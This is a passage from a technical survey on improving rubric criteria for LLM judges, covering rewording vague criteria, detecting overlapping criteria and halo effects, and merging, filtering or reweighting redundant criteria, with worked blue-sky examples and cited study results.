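Only the two gains on SummEval met the standard the researchers had set in advance for agreement between judges. Alpha rose there from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges did not come measurably closer to the experts. The uncertainty range for that comparison is −0.037 to +0.021, so there could have been a small gain or a small loss.

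The HealthBench result is less informative because the procedure edited only five of its 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the test items. None of the five had suitable examples to add.

The SummEval result most likely arose because the editor couldn't know what the human graders meant. Suppose three judges take Engagingness to mean that an explanation includes a story, and two take it to mean that it asks the child a question, while the parents who supply the human grades care about stories. An explanation with a story and no question gets three passes and two fails. If the editor rewrites the criterion to require a story, all five judges will pass the explanation and match the parents. If the editor requires a question instead, all five will fail it and contradict the parents. Agreement between the judges rises by the same amount in both cases.

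Averaging over five judges may also have hidden some of the benefit, because it already evens out some of the differences in how they read the criterion. Making their readings more alike therefore doesn't necessarily improve the average.

On all three collections, the judges agreed slightly more with people when the editor rewrote randomly chosen clauses than when it rewrote the contested ones, though chance could explain the differences. A simple request to rewrite the whole description more clearly changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every collection. Judges that agreed more with each other weren't always more consistent when they repeated a grading. On SummEval, Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself in 8.6% of repeated gradings with the original wording and 11.3% with the edited wording.

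The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, and this overlap may favour edits that those judges interpret the same way. The editor also had only one attempt at each clause. The researchers suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then consulting a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites rules to reduce disagreement within a panel of models. The rules govern how an AI system should behave, and many are vague. "Minimize harm", for instance, might cover only physical harm or also harm to someone's feelings or reputation. On 5,000 scenarios from real chats, rewriting the rules made the panel more consistent, and so did telling the models how to interpret them. Given the result on SummEval, greater consistency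 alone doesn't show that the panel interpreted the rules as their writers intended.

### Reducing undeserved high scores

PReMISE instead refines criteria to reduce how often a judge gives a high score to a response that lacks the quality the criterion is meant to measure. Roy and colleagues tested each criterion on responses designed to expose this fault. They defined a high score as 7 or more out of 10 and counted it as undeserved if a second model, which hadn't seen the score, decided that the response violated the criterion's purpose.

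For each criterion, a model received examples of correct, mistaken and borderline grading, then proposed edits from the fixed list. The system accepted an edit only if it lowered the rate of undeserved scores on separate data without reducing the judges' reliability there. If no edit passed, the criterion stayed as it was.

The rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha between the judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Dropping the reliability condition lowered the rate further, to 29.9%, but also lowered alpha to 0.488. The refined sets also had 18 criteria instead of 20, so the wording may not account for the whole improvement. The second model makes mistakes too. Human graders confirmed 16 of the 22 responses it had flagged.

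Fixing this fault didn't make the judge better at predicting people's choices. Given two ordinary responses, the judge chose the same one as people 65.0% of the time before the refinement and 64.9% afterwards. The refinement may still be worthwhile, particularly if developers use the scores to train a model, because the model may learn to produce whatever earns a high score.

PReMISE's results also show a drawback of observable wording. The rate of undeserved scores was initially 46.4% for its specific criteria, against 33.0% for the set of four broad ones. Roy and colleagues think this is because a precise description makes it clearer what a response must appear to do. For example, "Can you guess what I had for lunch?" gives a child something to guess but explains nothing about the sky. A criterion that lists observable features may therefore also need a cap or a clause on what earns no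 credit.

### What human scores add

An editor can use human scores to work out which reading of a criterion people had in mind. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used 200 essays with human scores for each collection it tested. In each of ten rounds, a model graded ten of the essays and explained its scores. It was then shown where its scores differed from the human graders' and rewrote the rubric. The system kept the new version only if it improved agreement with human scores on a separate hundred essays.

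The researchers used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement, which penalises large differences in score more heavily than small ones. On ASAP, a collection of school essays, refinement raised agreement for four of the five models, by up to 0.47. On TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English, it raised agreement for only two, by up to 0.19.

Refinement didn't need to start from a detailed rubric. In one comparison on ASAP, refinement improved the official rubric from 0.26 to 0.46, and improved a single sentence telling the model to rate the essay's content from 1 to 6 from 0.17 to 0.48. On TOEFL11, the official rubric got slightly worse, from 0.58 to 0.56, while the single sentence improved from 0.57 to 0.64. The refined rubrics contained rules that assigned a specific score if the judge observed a certain feature, much like the edits to observable wording.

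Some of these gains come from matching how strict the human graders were, rather than from removing vagueness. A judge that interprets the criterion correctly but marks every essay one point too low will agree better with people once the rubric tells it to be more generous. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Its system, RULERS, fixes the interpretation of each criterion, bases the judge's decisions on evidence in the text, and separately adjusts the scores to the scale that human graders use. On four benchmarks, it agreed better with human scores in most of the settings tested, and its scores changed less when the researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning.

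Human scores can help a developer choose between interpretations of a criterion only if the people who gave them shared an interpretation. If half the parents rewarded stories and half rewarded questions, their average grade would represent neither view. The developer could have several judges grade a batch of explanations, pick out the ones the judges disagree on, and ask a few parents to grade those and give reasons. If most of the parents reward stories, the new wording of Engagingness should reward them too. If the parents are as divided as the judges, the developer has to decide what the criterion is for before rewriting it.

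## Measuring whether criteria overlap

In the invented scores for the blue sky, each explanation had the same mark for Simple Words as for Child-Friendly Language. If a judge's scores on the two criteria matched this closely over hundreds of explanations, there would be three possible causes, and more than one could be at work:

- **Same meaning.** Both descriptions ask for words that suit a young child, so the judge grades one quality twice.
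- **Qualities that occur together.** A writer who picks easy words for a child usually picks a friendly tone as well. The criteria differ, but few texts have one quality without the other.
- **Halo.** The judge forms a general impression of the explanation and lets it affect both scores. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented this effect in people's ratings in 1920.

Merging criteria makes sense only when their descriptions mean the same thing. If two qualities usually occur together, a merged criterion would make it harder to identify the occasional text that has one but not the other. If the scores correlate because of a halo effect, where the grader's impression of one quality influences the score for another, the criteria may be fine and the grading needs to change.

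The common tests for overlap differ in which causes they can detect.

| Result of the test | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The descriptions are similar | Same meaning |
| The scores correlate | Any of the three |
| The set has few effective dimensions | Any of the three |
| The scores correlate for one grader but not between graders | Halo |
| Damaging one quality in a text lowers both scores | Same meaning or halo |

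### Similar descriptions

Comparing the descriptions of criteria requires no graded texts. A program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the lists for two criteria match. In PReMISE, Roy and colleagues group criteria by this kind of similarity. They then divide each group into sets of criteria that measure the same thing, rather than assuming that the whole group overlaps.

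The further step is needed because two criteria can share most of their words but test different things, for example "The explanation asks the child a question" and "The explanation answers the child's question". The developer can also check a pair by trying to write a text that clearly meets one criterion and fails the other. If several people try and nobody can, the two criteria probably mean the same thing.

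Similar wording seems to predict some real redundancy. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how well the verdict on one criterion predicts the verdict on another. The overall quality of the response, as estimated by a statistical model, explained 72.8% to 85.3% of this dependence, depending on the dataset. After accounting for overall quality, the share of the most similarly worded pairs that still showed dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. The analysis doesn't show whether overall quality was a property of the responses or an impression formed by the judge.

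### Correlated scores

Scores on two criteria can correlate perfectly without being equal. If every explanation scored two points lower on Child-Friendly Language than on Simple Words, the correlation would still be 1, because the two scores would rise and fall by the same amount.

The correlation between two criteria depends heavily on which texts the developer grades. Almost any two criteria will correlate highly in a batch that mixes explanations from an excellent model with near-gibberish from a very weak one, because the gibberish fails both. In a batch from the excellent model alone, Accuracy and Engagingness might be only weakly correlated.

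In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found extremely high correlations between criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In one set of comparisons, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The researchers concluded that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

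Halo is a plausible explanation, but the other two causes could also have contributed. The descriptions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher. The models being graded ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably poor in nearly every respect. A correlation of 0.93 is a good reason to investigate these criteria, but it doesn't show that any of them should be removed.

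Even strongly correlated criteria can each affect decisions. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria to grade 210 attempts at consulting tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, which the researchers interpret as a sign of two or three underlying qualities. But each criterion had a distinct effect on which attempts met the benchmark's standard for acceptance, three of them mainly by blocking attempts close to the threshold. Similarly, Accuracy and Simple Words might agree on 19 explanations out of 20 and disagree on the one about the mirror, which the developer most needs to catch.

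A correlation is also easier to interpret alongside how well each criterion agrees with itself. Suppose that repeated gradings correlate at only 0.7 on Simple Words and 0.7 on Child-Friendly Language. A correlation of 0.65 between the two criteria is then nearly as high as the noise allows. One way to correct for this is to divide the correlation between the criteria by the square root of the product of their self-correlations:

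0.65 / √(0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.93

Feuer and colleagues include a ratio of this kind in their index of how well a benchmark separates its criteria. The index also includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a criterion's scores are across questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because errors that occur in clusters can raise alpha.

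### Counting effective dimensions

With ten criteria there are 45 correlations to inspect. Effective dimensionality summarises them in one number, which estimates how many independent directions the scores vary in. Suppose the developer's scores have these correlations:

| | Simple Words | Child-Friendly Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Words | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Child-Friendly Language | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
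| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation uses the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much the scores vary along each independent direction. The two language scores mostly rise and fall together, and that shared direction has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The difference between them varies very little, with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Accuracy is unrelated to both and has an eigenvalue of 1.0. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of criteria, here 3. Writing them as λ₁ to λₙ, one common formula is

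effective dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

For the three criteria, this gives

(1.9 + 1.0 + 0.1)² / (1.9² + 1.0² + 0.1²) = 9 / 4.62 ≈ 1.95

Three unrelated criteria would give 3, and three with identical scores would give 1. The developer's set behaves almost like two criteria. A spreadsheet can do the calculation without finding the eigenvalues, because the denominator equals the sum of the squares of every number in the table. Here, that is three 1s plus two 0.81s, or 4.62.

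The number of effective dimensions doesn't show which criteria overlap, so the developer still has to look at the correlations. A high value isn't always good, because if a judge picked its scores at random, the three criteria would have close to three effective dimensions even though they measured nothing.

Different formulas can also give very different answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same idea to judges instead of criteria, to find out how many independent opinions a panel of nine provides. With an average correlation r between the judges' errors, its main formula for n judges is equivalent to

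effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The formula used above for the developer's criteria would give about 3.9 from the same correlations, so figures for two sets are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

When a judge gives an overall verdict as well as separate scores, the scores ought to account for most of it. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the verdict from the scores:

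oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict in comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight of that criterion, k is the number of criteria and εᵢ is the part the scores fail to predict. β₀ is a constant. The share of the variation in verdicts that the scores explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. R² is 1 if the scores predict every verdict exactly. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever R² was higher. The unexplained share, 1 − R², was large for most judges:

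| Judge | Unexplained, no reasoning before the verdict | Unexplained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Feuer and colleagues take these figures as evidence that judges depart from the rubric, but some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The prompt had judges decide how much each criterion should count for the particular task, so a judge that followed it would weigh correctness heavily for a mathematics question and style heavily for a poem. A regression with one set of weights for every request counts the resulting variation as unexplained. The program also failed to extract 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's answers, depending on the set of comparisons, and recorded each failure as no preference, which may have distorted DeepSeek's result.

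When criteria overlap, the regression also can't reliably show how much each one mattered. If Simple Words and Child-Friendly Language always had the same score, a weight of 0.4 on either one would give the same predictions, and so the same R², as 0.2 on both.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) estimates one kind of bias as √(1 − R²) and uses the estimate to help determine how to adjust a judge's scores. If a judge had only adapted its weights to the task, the estimate would count that legitimate variation as bias.

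### Comparing criteria across graders

Scores from a second grader can help separate halo from the other causes. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the underlying method in 1959 for psychological tests. They measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations. In evaluation, the criteria are the traits, and the graders can serve as the methods.

Suppose a judge and a parent both grade a batch of explanations for Simple Words and Engagingness, with these invented results:

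| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same criterion, judge and parent | 0.5 |
| Different criteria, both graded by the judge | 0.6 |
| Different criteria, both graded by the parent | 0.2 |
| Different criteria, one graded by the judge and the other by the parent | 0.1 |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks for this method. First, scores for the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ. Here the correlation is 0.5, which is moderate. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlation between scores for different traits. It is higher than the one between graders (0.1), but not the one within the judge's own scores (0.6). Third, scores for different traits shouldn't correlate much more when they come from the same method, but here they do, at 0.6 for the judge alone and 0.1 between the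 graders. The judge's scores for simple words and engagement correlate more strongly with each other than with the parent's scores for the same qualities, which suggests halo.

If the correlation between the judge's Simple Words scores and the parent's Engagingness scores had also been about 0.5, a halo effect in one grader would be a poor explanation. The two criteria might mean the same thing, or explanations with simple words might actually be more engaging, but we couldn't tell which from this comparison.

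Desai and colleagues applied the checks to 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. Benchmarks intended to measure different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as those intended to measure the same one. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore have stable scores but the wrong label, and a criterion could be misnamed in the same way.

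In Hu and colleagues' early experiment on SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores for the four qualities mostly correlated far more with one another than the human experts' scores did. GPT-3.5 and the experts graded the same summaries, so the qualities of the texts alone can't explain the difference. Chehbouni and colleagues cite this study as a reason to doubt LLM judges' discriminant validity, which is the ability to tell apart things that are supposed to be different.

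A second language model is a weaker comparison than a person, because both models may form the same mistaken impression. In the panel of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. A halo effect shared by both judges would also raise the correlations between graders, so it would look like a real connection between the qualities.

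### Damaging one quality at a time

In ordinary texts, good qualities tend to occur together. A targeted edit separates them by damaging one quality and leaving the rest of the text alone. For example, changing "blue" to "red" in "the air scatters the blue part most" should lower only Accuracy. Adding "You are too little to understand this" should lower Child-Friendly Language but leave Simple Words unchanged.

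People need to decide in advance which scores should change. Replacing "bounces" with "ricochets" should lower the Simple Words score, but a child who doesn't know the word may also lose interest, so a small fall in Engagingness would be reasonable.

Hu and colleagues used this method in 2024 with 18 kinds of edit and 11 criteria. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each in all 18 ways. On a sample, human annotators judged which criteria each edit should affect. With detailed descriptions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. The table shows the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the edits, with the quality each edit was meant to damage in bold.

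| Edit | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.06 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.91 | **3.68** |

Uncommon phrases, such as "procure a tablet" for "buy a tablet", came closest to the ideal result, lowering the score for simplicity and hardly changing the others. A conflicting fact lowered the score for grammaticality by 2.78 points, although the grammar was as good as before. The best explanation is a halo effect, in which the judge apparently treated a serious error as a reason to mark everything down. A connection between the two qualities in the texts can't explain the drop, because the edit had broken that connection. Similar descriptions don't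 explain it well either, because those of grammaticality and non-contradiction have little in common.

Changing the order of the sentences reveals a different fault, which is that the judge barely detects the damage. Coherence fell by only 0.15. The other scores also stayed almost the same, but that isn't evidence that the judge scores coherence separately from them, because the edit can test for overlap only if it lowers the score it was meant to lower.

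GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing deliberate damage to a text, but worse at keeping scores on unrelated criteria unchanged. GPT-3.5 scored different criteria more alike when their descriptions were less detailed, but grammatical and factual errors still affected its scores across criteria when the descriptions were detailed. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

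*A Judge Should Know What Changed* is a newer test of whether judges notice the damage at all, using the single criterion of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence supports. Some edits widened what the claim covered, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three annotators labelled every edited sentence without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits that most annotators agreed had changed the claim as intended.

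At thresholds that kept verdicts steady under harmless edits, the seven judges detected 38.3% of the wider claims and 26.2% of the more certain ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% overall. The study doesn't measure halo, because it had no other criteria whose scores could have wrongly changed. But it does show that judges miss many targeted edits, and a developer can't learn anything about overlap from an edit the judge misses.

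The annotators also had to check the edits. In an early batch, the model meant to add harmless padding inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound more certain. The annotators judged that 67.4% of these edits had changed the claim. Without this check, a developer would have mistaken the judge's correct responses to those changes for errors.

### Halo in judges and people

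Human graders also show halo, so developers need to know whether LLM judges show more of it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the two in a pre-registered study, in which the hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on the exam's five official criteria. The study also included English school essays from the ASAP collection, which two trained human graders had scored.

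The judges' scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on several criteria at once. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion. Sunkavalli then subtracted the model's predicted scores from the actual scores and measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in the differences.

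The planned comparison was between the judges' halo on the Portuguese essays and the human graders' halo on two sets of English essays. The judges seemed to show more halo, but they had graded different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the judges showed less halo than the humans did.

| Comparison | Halo in judges | Halo in trained human graders |
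|---|---|---|
| Planned: Portuguese essays for judges, English for humans | 0.26 on average | 0.15 on average |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human grader on either set. The matched comparison is fairer, but Sunkavalli added it after seeing the first result, in response to an independent review, and regards the question as unresolved. The measure also changes with who is included in the statistical model. The same human graders had halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when it included only people and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges, so a halo figure from one study can't serve as a standard for another.

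### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

One possible remedy for halo is to have the judge score each criterion in a separate request, so that its earlier scores can't influence later ones. Sunkavalli tested this with the six cheapest judges on some of the same Portuguese essays. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. This part of the study was exploratory, and Sunkavalli didn't report whether the separate scores were closer to human ones.

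Scoring each criterion in a separate request doesn't entirely remove the halo effect, because a judge can form a general impression from the text alone. When Hu and colleagues asked about one criterion per prompt, a conflicting fact still lowered grammar scores. They also added the definitions of other criteria to the prompt to clarify what belonged under each, but this made no consistent difference.

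Feuer and colleagues had judges grade correctness, conciseness and style separately as well as together with the other criteria. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that grading all the criteria together did not cause their main findings. The stable ranking is only indirect evidence for this, since they did not report how strongly the separately graded criteria correlated.

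The most recent comparison found little practical difference between having judges read one criterion at a time and having them read the whole rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both ways on material from seven benchmarks with human grades. They mainly wanted to know whether decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation, could replace such judges, and the answer was the same either way. The study compared accuracy and agreement, so halo could still have differed between the two.

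If the judge grades each criterion separately, a rubric with ten criteria needs ten requests per text, although Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises much less than the number of requests. The extra cost is easiest to justify when the developer uses the separate scores to decide what to fix. For example, if Engagingness is low only because the judge disliked a factual error, adding a livelier story won't help. When only the ranking of models matters, grading the whole rubric at once may be good enough.

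## Merging and removing redundant criteria

Two criteria that measure the same quality give it a double share of the total. Suppose the judge grades two new explanations of the blue sky on the developer's four criteria, with equal weights:

| Criterion | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 5 |
| Engagingness | 7 | 5 |
| Simple Words | 4 | 8 |
| Child-Friendly Language | 4 | 8 |
| Total, four criteria | 6.0 | 6.5 |
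| Total, last two merged | 6.67 | 6.0 |

Text B wins while language counts twice. If the developer merges the last two criteria and the scores of 4 and 8 carry over, language drops from a half to a third of the total and Text A wins, although neither text has changed. The texts would tie if language made up three sevenths of the total, or about 43%, so the right winner depends on how much language should matter. The developer never decided that for the original list, where language made up half the total because two of the criteria were about it.

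Decision analysis, the study of choices between options with several advantages and drawbacks, has a long-standing rule against redundant criteria. In their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote that the attributes used to compare options should be non-redundant, so that nobody counts the same consequence twice. For example, someone who scores flats on both distance to work and commuting time gives the journey extra weight, perhaps without meaning to.

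The same thing happens with pass-or-fail criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses about longer hours, one of which explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other, less informative response wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

### Merging thousands of criteria

A person can find duplicates among four criteria by reading them, but PReMISE, a system from Roy and colleagues, starts with thousands. A model writes new criteria for each of 1,000 ranked pairs of responses, which produced 3,151 candidates on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. PReMISE then condenses the candidates in a loop.

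1. Embed: a program computes an embedding for each criterion.
2. Cluster: it groups criteria whose embeddings are close together.
3. Subdivide: a language model picks out sets of criteria within each cluster that measure the same quality, with at most five in a set. Criteria that match no others stay as they are.
4. Rewrite: the model replaces each set with one criterion describing what its members share. The program records which candidates the new criterion came from.
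5. Repeat: the system starts again with the shorter list, for up to ten rounds. It stops sooner if the list is short enough or a round shortens it by no more than 5%.

Three rounds of merging shrank the list from 3,151 criteria to 2,239, then 1,212, then 711. Each merge could combine at most five criteria, so after three rounds one criterion could represent up to 125 candidates.

The system then deletes all but the 40 criteria that each represent at least ten candidates, and from these it selects 20 that are well supported and different from one another. This favours common faults over rare ones. If only two explanations in a thousand told the child to look towards the sun, a criterion against that advice would represent too few candidates to be kept.

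### Deciding whether two criteria are the same

Roy and colleagues' rule for the third step is to merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Under this rule, "factual accuracy about biology" and "factual accuracy about SQL", a database language, stay separate despite their similar wording. The prompt printed in the paper doesn't include the rule. Its looser instructions are to find criteria that measure the same fundamental quality and to keep them separate when in doubt, so the model may have merged some criteria that the rule would keep separate.

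If Child-Friendly Language covers only vocabulary, the developer should merge it with Simple Words, because no text could do well on one and badly on the other. If it also covers tone, the two should stay separate, because "You are too little to understand light" scores high on Simple Words and low on Child-Friendly Language. Vocabulary would still count twice, which the developer could fix by removing it from Child-Friendly Language and renaming that criterion Friendly Tone.

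The criteria Simple Words and Engagingness should stay separate even if their scores correlate at 0.9. "Air makes the sky blue" is simple but dull, while an exciting story about a photon crossing the stratosphere is engaging but doesn't use simple words. Aich and colleagues give a similar example from software, where one criterion is whether code compiles and another is whether it passes its tests. Code that doesn't compile can't pass, so the verdicts will often match, but code can compile and still fail the tests.

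Researchers disagree about whether to keep both criteria when one is a more specific version of the other. The merging prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of model-written rubrics, allows a merge only if the two have exactly the same meaning, so "Verify code compiles" and "Verify code compiles without warnings" stay separate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, William Shen and colleagues at Meta have a model reject a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if either contains the other.

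| Source | Two criteria are redundant if | General and specific versions |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | No response could score high on one and low on the other | Keep both |
| *RubricHub* | Their meaning, action and scope are identical | Keep both |
| Aich and colleagues | Removing one would change only how many points a quality earns | Redundant |
| Shen and colleagues | One covers at least 70% of the other, or contains it | Redundant |

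Suppose a developer has the criteria "The explanation makes a comparison" and "The explanation compares light to something the child has touched". A text that compares light to a bouncy ball gets two points, one that compares light to radio waves gets one, and one with no comparison gets none. Together, the criteria work like a three-level scale, which the developer may want. But they also make comparisons count twice as much as any quality with a single criterion. A developer who wants the three levels without the extra weight can keep both criteria and halve their weights.

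### Deleting and filtering

Deleting one of two true duplicates changes the total in the same way as merging them, without the risk that a rewritten criterion will mean something new. But a model may mark each as redundant with the other, and a program may then delete both. To prevent this, the auditor prompt from Wang and colleagues allows a criterion to be deleted for redundancy only if it fully duplicates one that the auditor keeps.

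A model that filters criteria by reading their descriptions can miss overlap. Shen and colleagues instruct the model to treat "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" as the same requirement. Yet one of their filtered sets, 30 criteria for an email selling a service that speeds up websites, still contained obvious repetition. Two criteria give credit for mentioning better search rankings, and two for tailoring the offer to the recipient's line of business. Only one covers the user's request that the email be as short as possible. A long email could therefore earn four points for two ideas and lose one for its length.

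Other filters are based on the scores instead of the wording. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used such filters to remove 4,512 of the 12,920 criteria in a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese. They removed criteria that all 16 tested models passed or all failed, criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and criteria whose verdict changed when the judge repeated it. Three judges then ranked all 16 models in the same order, whereas before filtering at least one pair of judges had agreed on only 14 of the ranks. The judges' unanimity on individual criteria fell slightly, from 87.6% to 83.8%, because the filters had removed many of the easiest cases.

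The average gap between neighbouring models also grew by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100, which the researchers present as an improvement in how well the benchmark distinguishes models. The whole increase could come from dividing by fewer criteria. Removing a criterion that every model passes leaves the differences in points earned unchanged, but those differences are then divided by a smaller total. If all 4,512 removed criteria had been like this, the gap would have grown by 54%.

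None of Prosa's filters tests for overlap, so two copies of the same criterion would normally both survive or both be removed. The filters can also remove an important criterion that current models already meet. If none of the 16 models told children to look at the sun, the filters would remove a criterion against doing so. Malaquias Junior and colleagues froze the filtered list for testing future models, so a later model could give that advice without losing a point.

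*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares responses from a stronger and a weaker model. It removes a criterion if the weaker model's pass rate is more than ten percentage points above the stronger model's, since the criterion may be rewarding the wrong thing. But a stronger model might also write more technical explanations, and the filter could then discard the criterion Simple Words. Shen and colleagues, whose filter inspired this one, recommend disabling such a check where people may prefer brevity or caution.

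Roy and colleagues use ranked pairs of responses to decide which criteria to remove, keeping a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs, but the longer response is preferred only about half the time. Averaged over UltraFeedback and three collections ranked by people, this selection raised the judge's agreement with the rankings from 65.0% to 68.6%. It also made the criteria less varied. On UltraFeedback, a set of 20 had 11 effective dimensions, compared with 15 without this selection.

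### Keeping both criteria at lower weights

A developer who isn't sure that two criteria are duplicates can keep both and reduce their weights. Shen and colleagues calculate the weights from the scores:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · **1**

Here w is the list of weights, **1** is a column of ones, ∝ means "in proportion to", and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each criterion's scores vary and how far each pair varies together. Multiplying the scores by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" them, converting them into uncorrelated scores with equal spread, which the method then weights equally.

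If two criteria have the same spread as the others, correlate at r with each other and don't correlate with anything else, the formula gives each a weight of 1/√(1 + r), compared with 1 for the rest. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 0.73. The result for the two texts is as follows:

| Weight of each language criterion | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no correction | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.73, correlation-aware | 6.32 | 6.26 |
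| 0.5, same effect as merging | 6.67 | 6.0 |

Text A now wins, but only narrowly, because the correction is partial. As the correlation approaches 1, the weights approach 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, whereas a merged criterion would have a weight of 1.

The square root comes from not knowing which criteria people care about. Shen and colleagues start from an upper limit on the probability that the judge picks the wrong response. This limit falls as the following ratio rises:

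(wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The list μ contains a measure of how strongly each criterion favours the response people prefer, and ᵀ turns a column into a row so that the lists can be multiplied. The numerator is larger when useful criteria get more weight, and the denominator is larger when criteria whose errors tend to coincide get large weights. If μ were known, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Finding μ requires human labels, so the researchers instead derive weights for the worst case, assuming that no criterion is known to be better than another after whitening.

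The table shows how often the judge chose the better response with each of three kinds of weights. The tests used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions, and about 10,200 human-ranked pairs from PPE.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights chosen by a model | Correlation-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
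| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

Correlation-aware weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points, but they beat a model's own choice of weights by only about one point. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, the smaller difference is three pairs. A test in which the system kept proposing criteria for longer gives better evidence that overlap was the problem. Accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with correlation-aware weights barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%.

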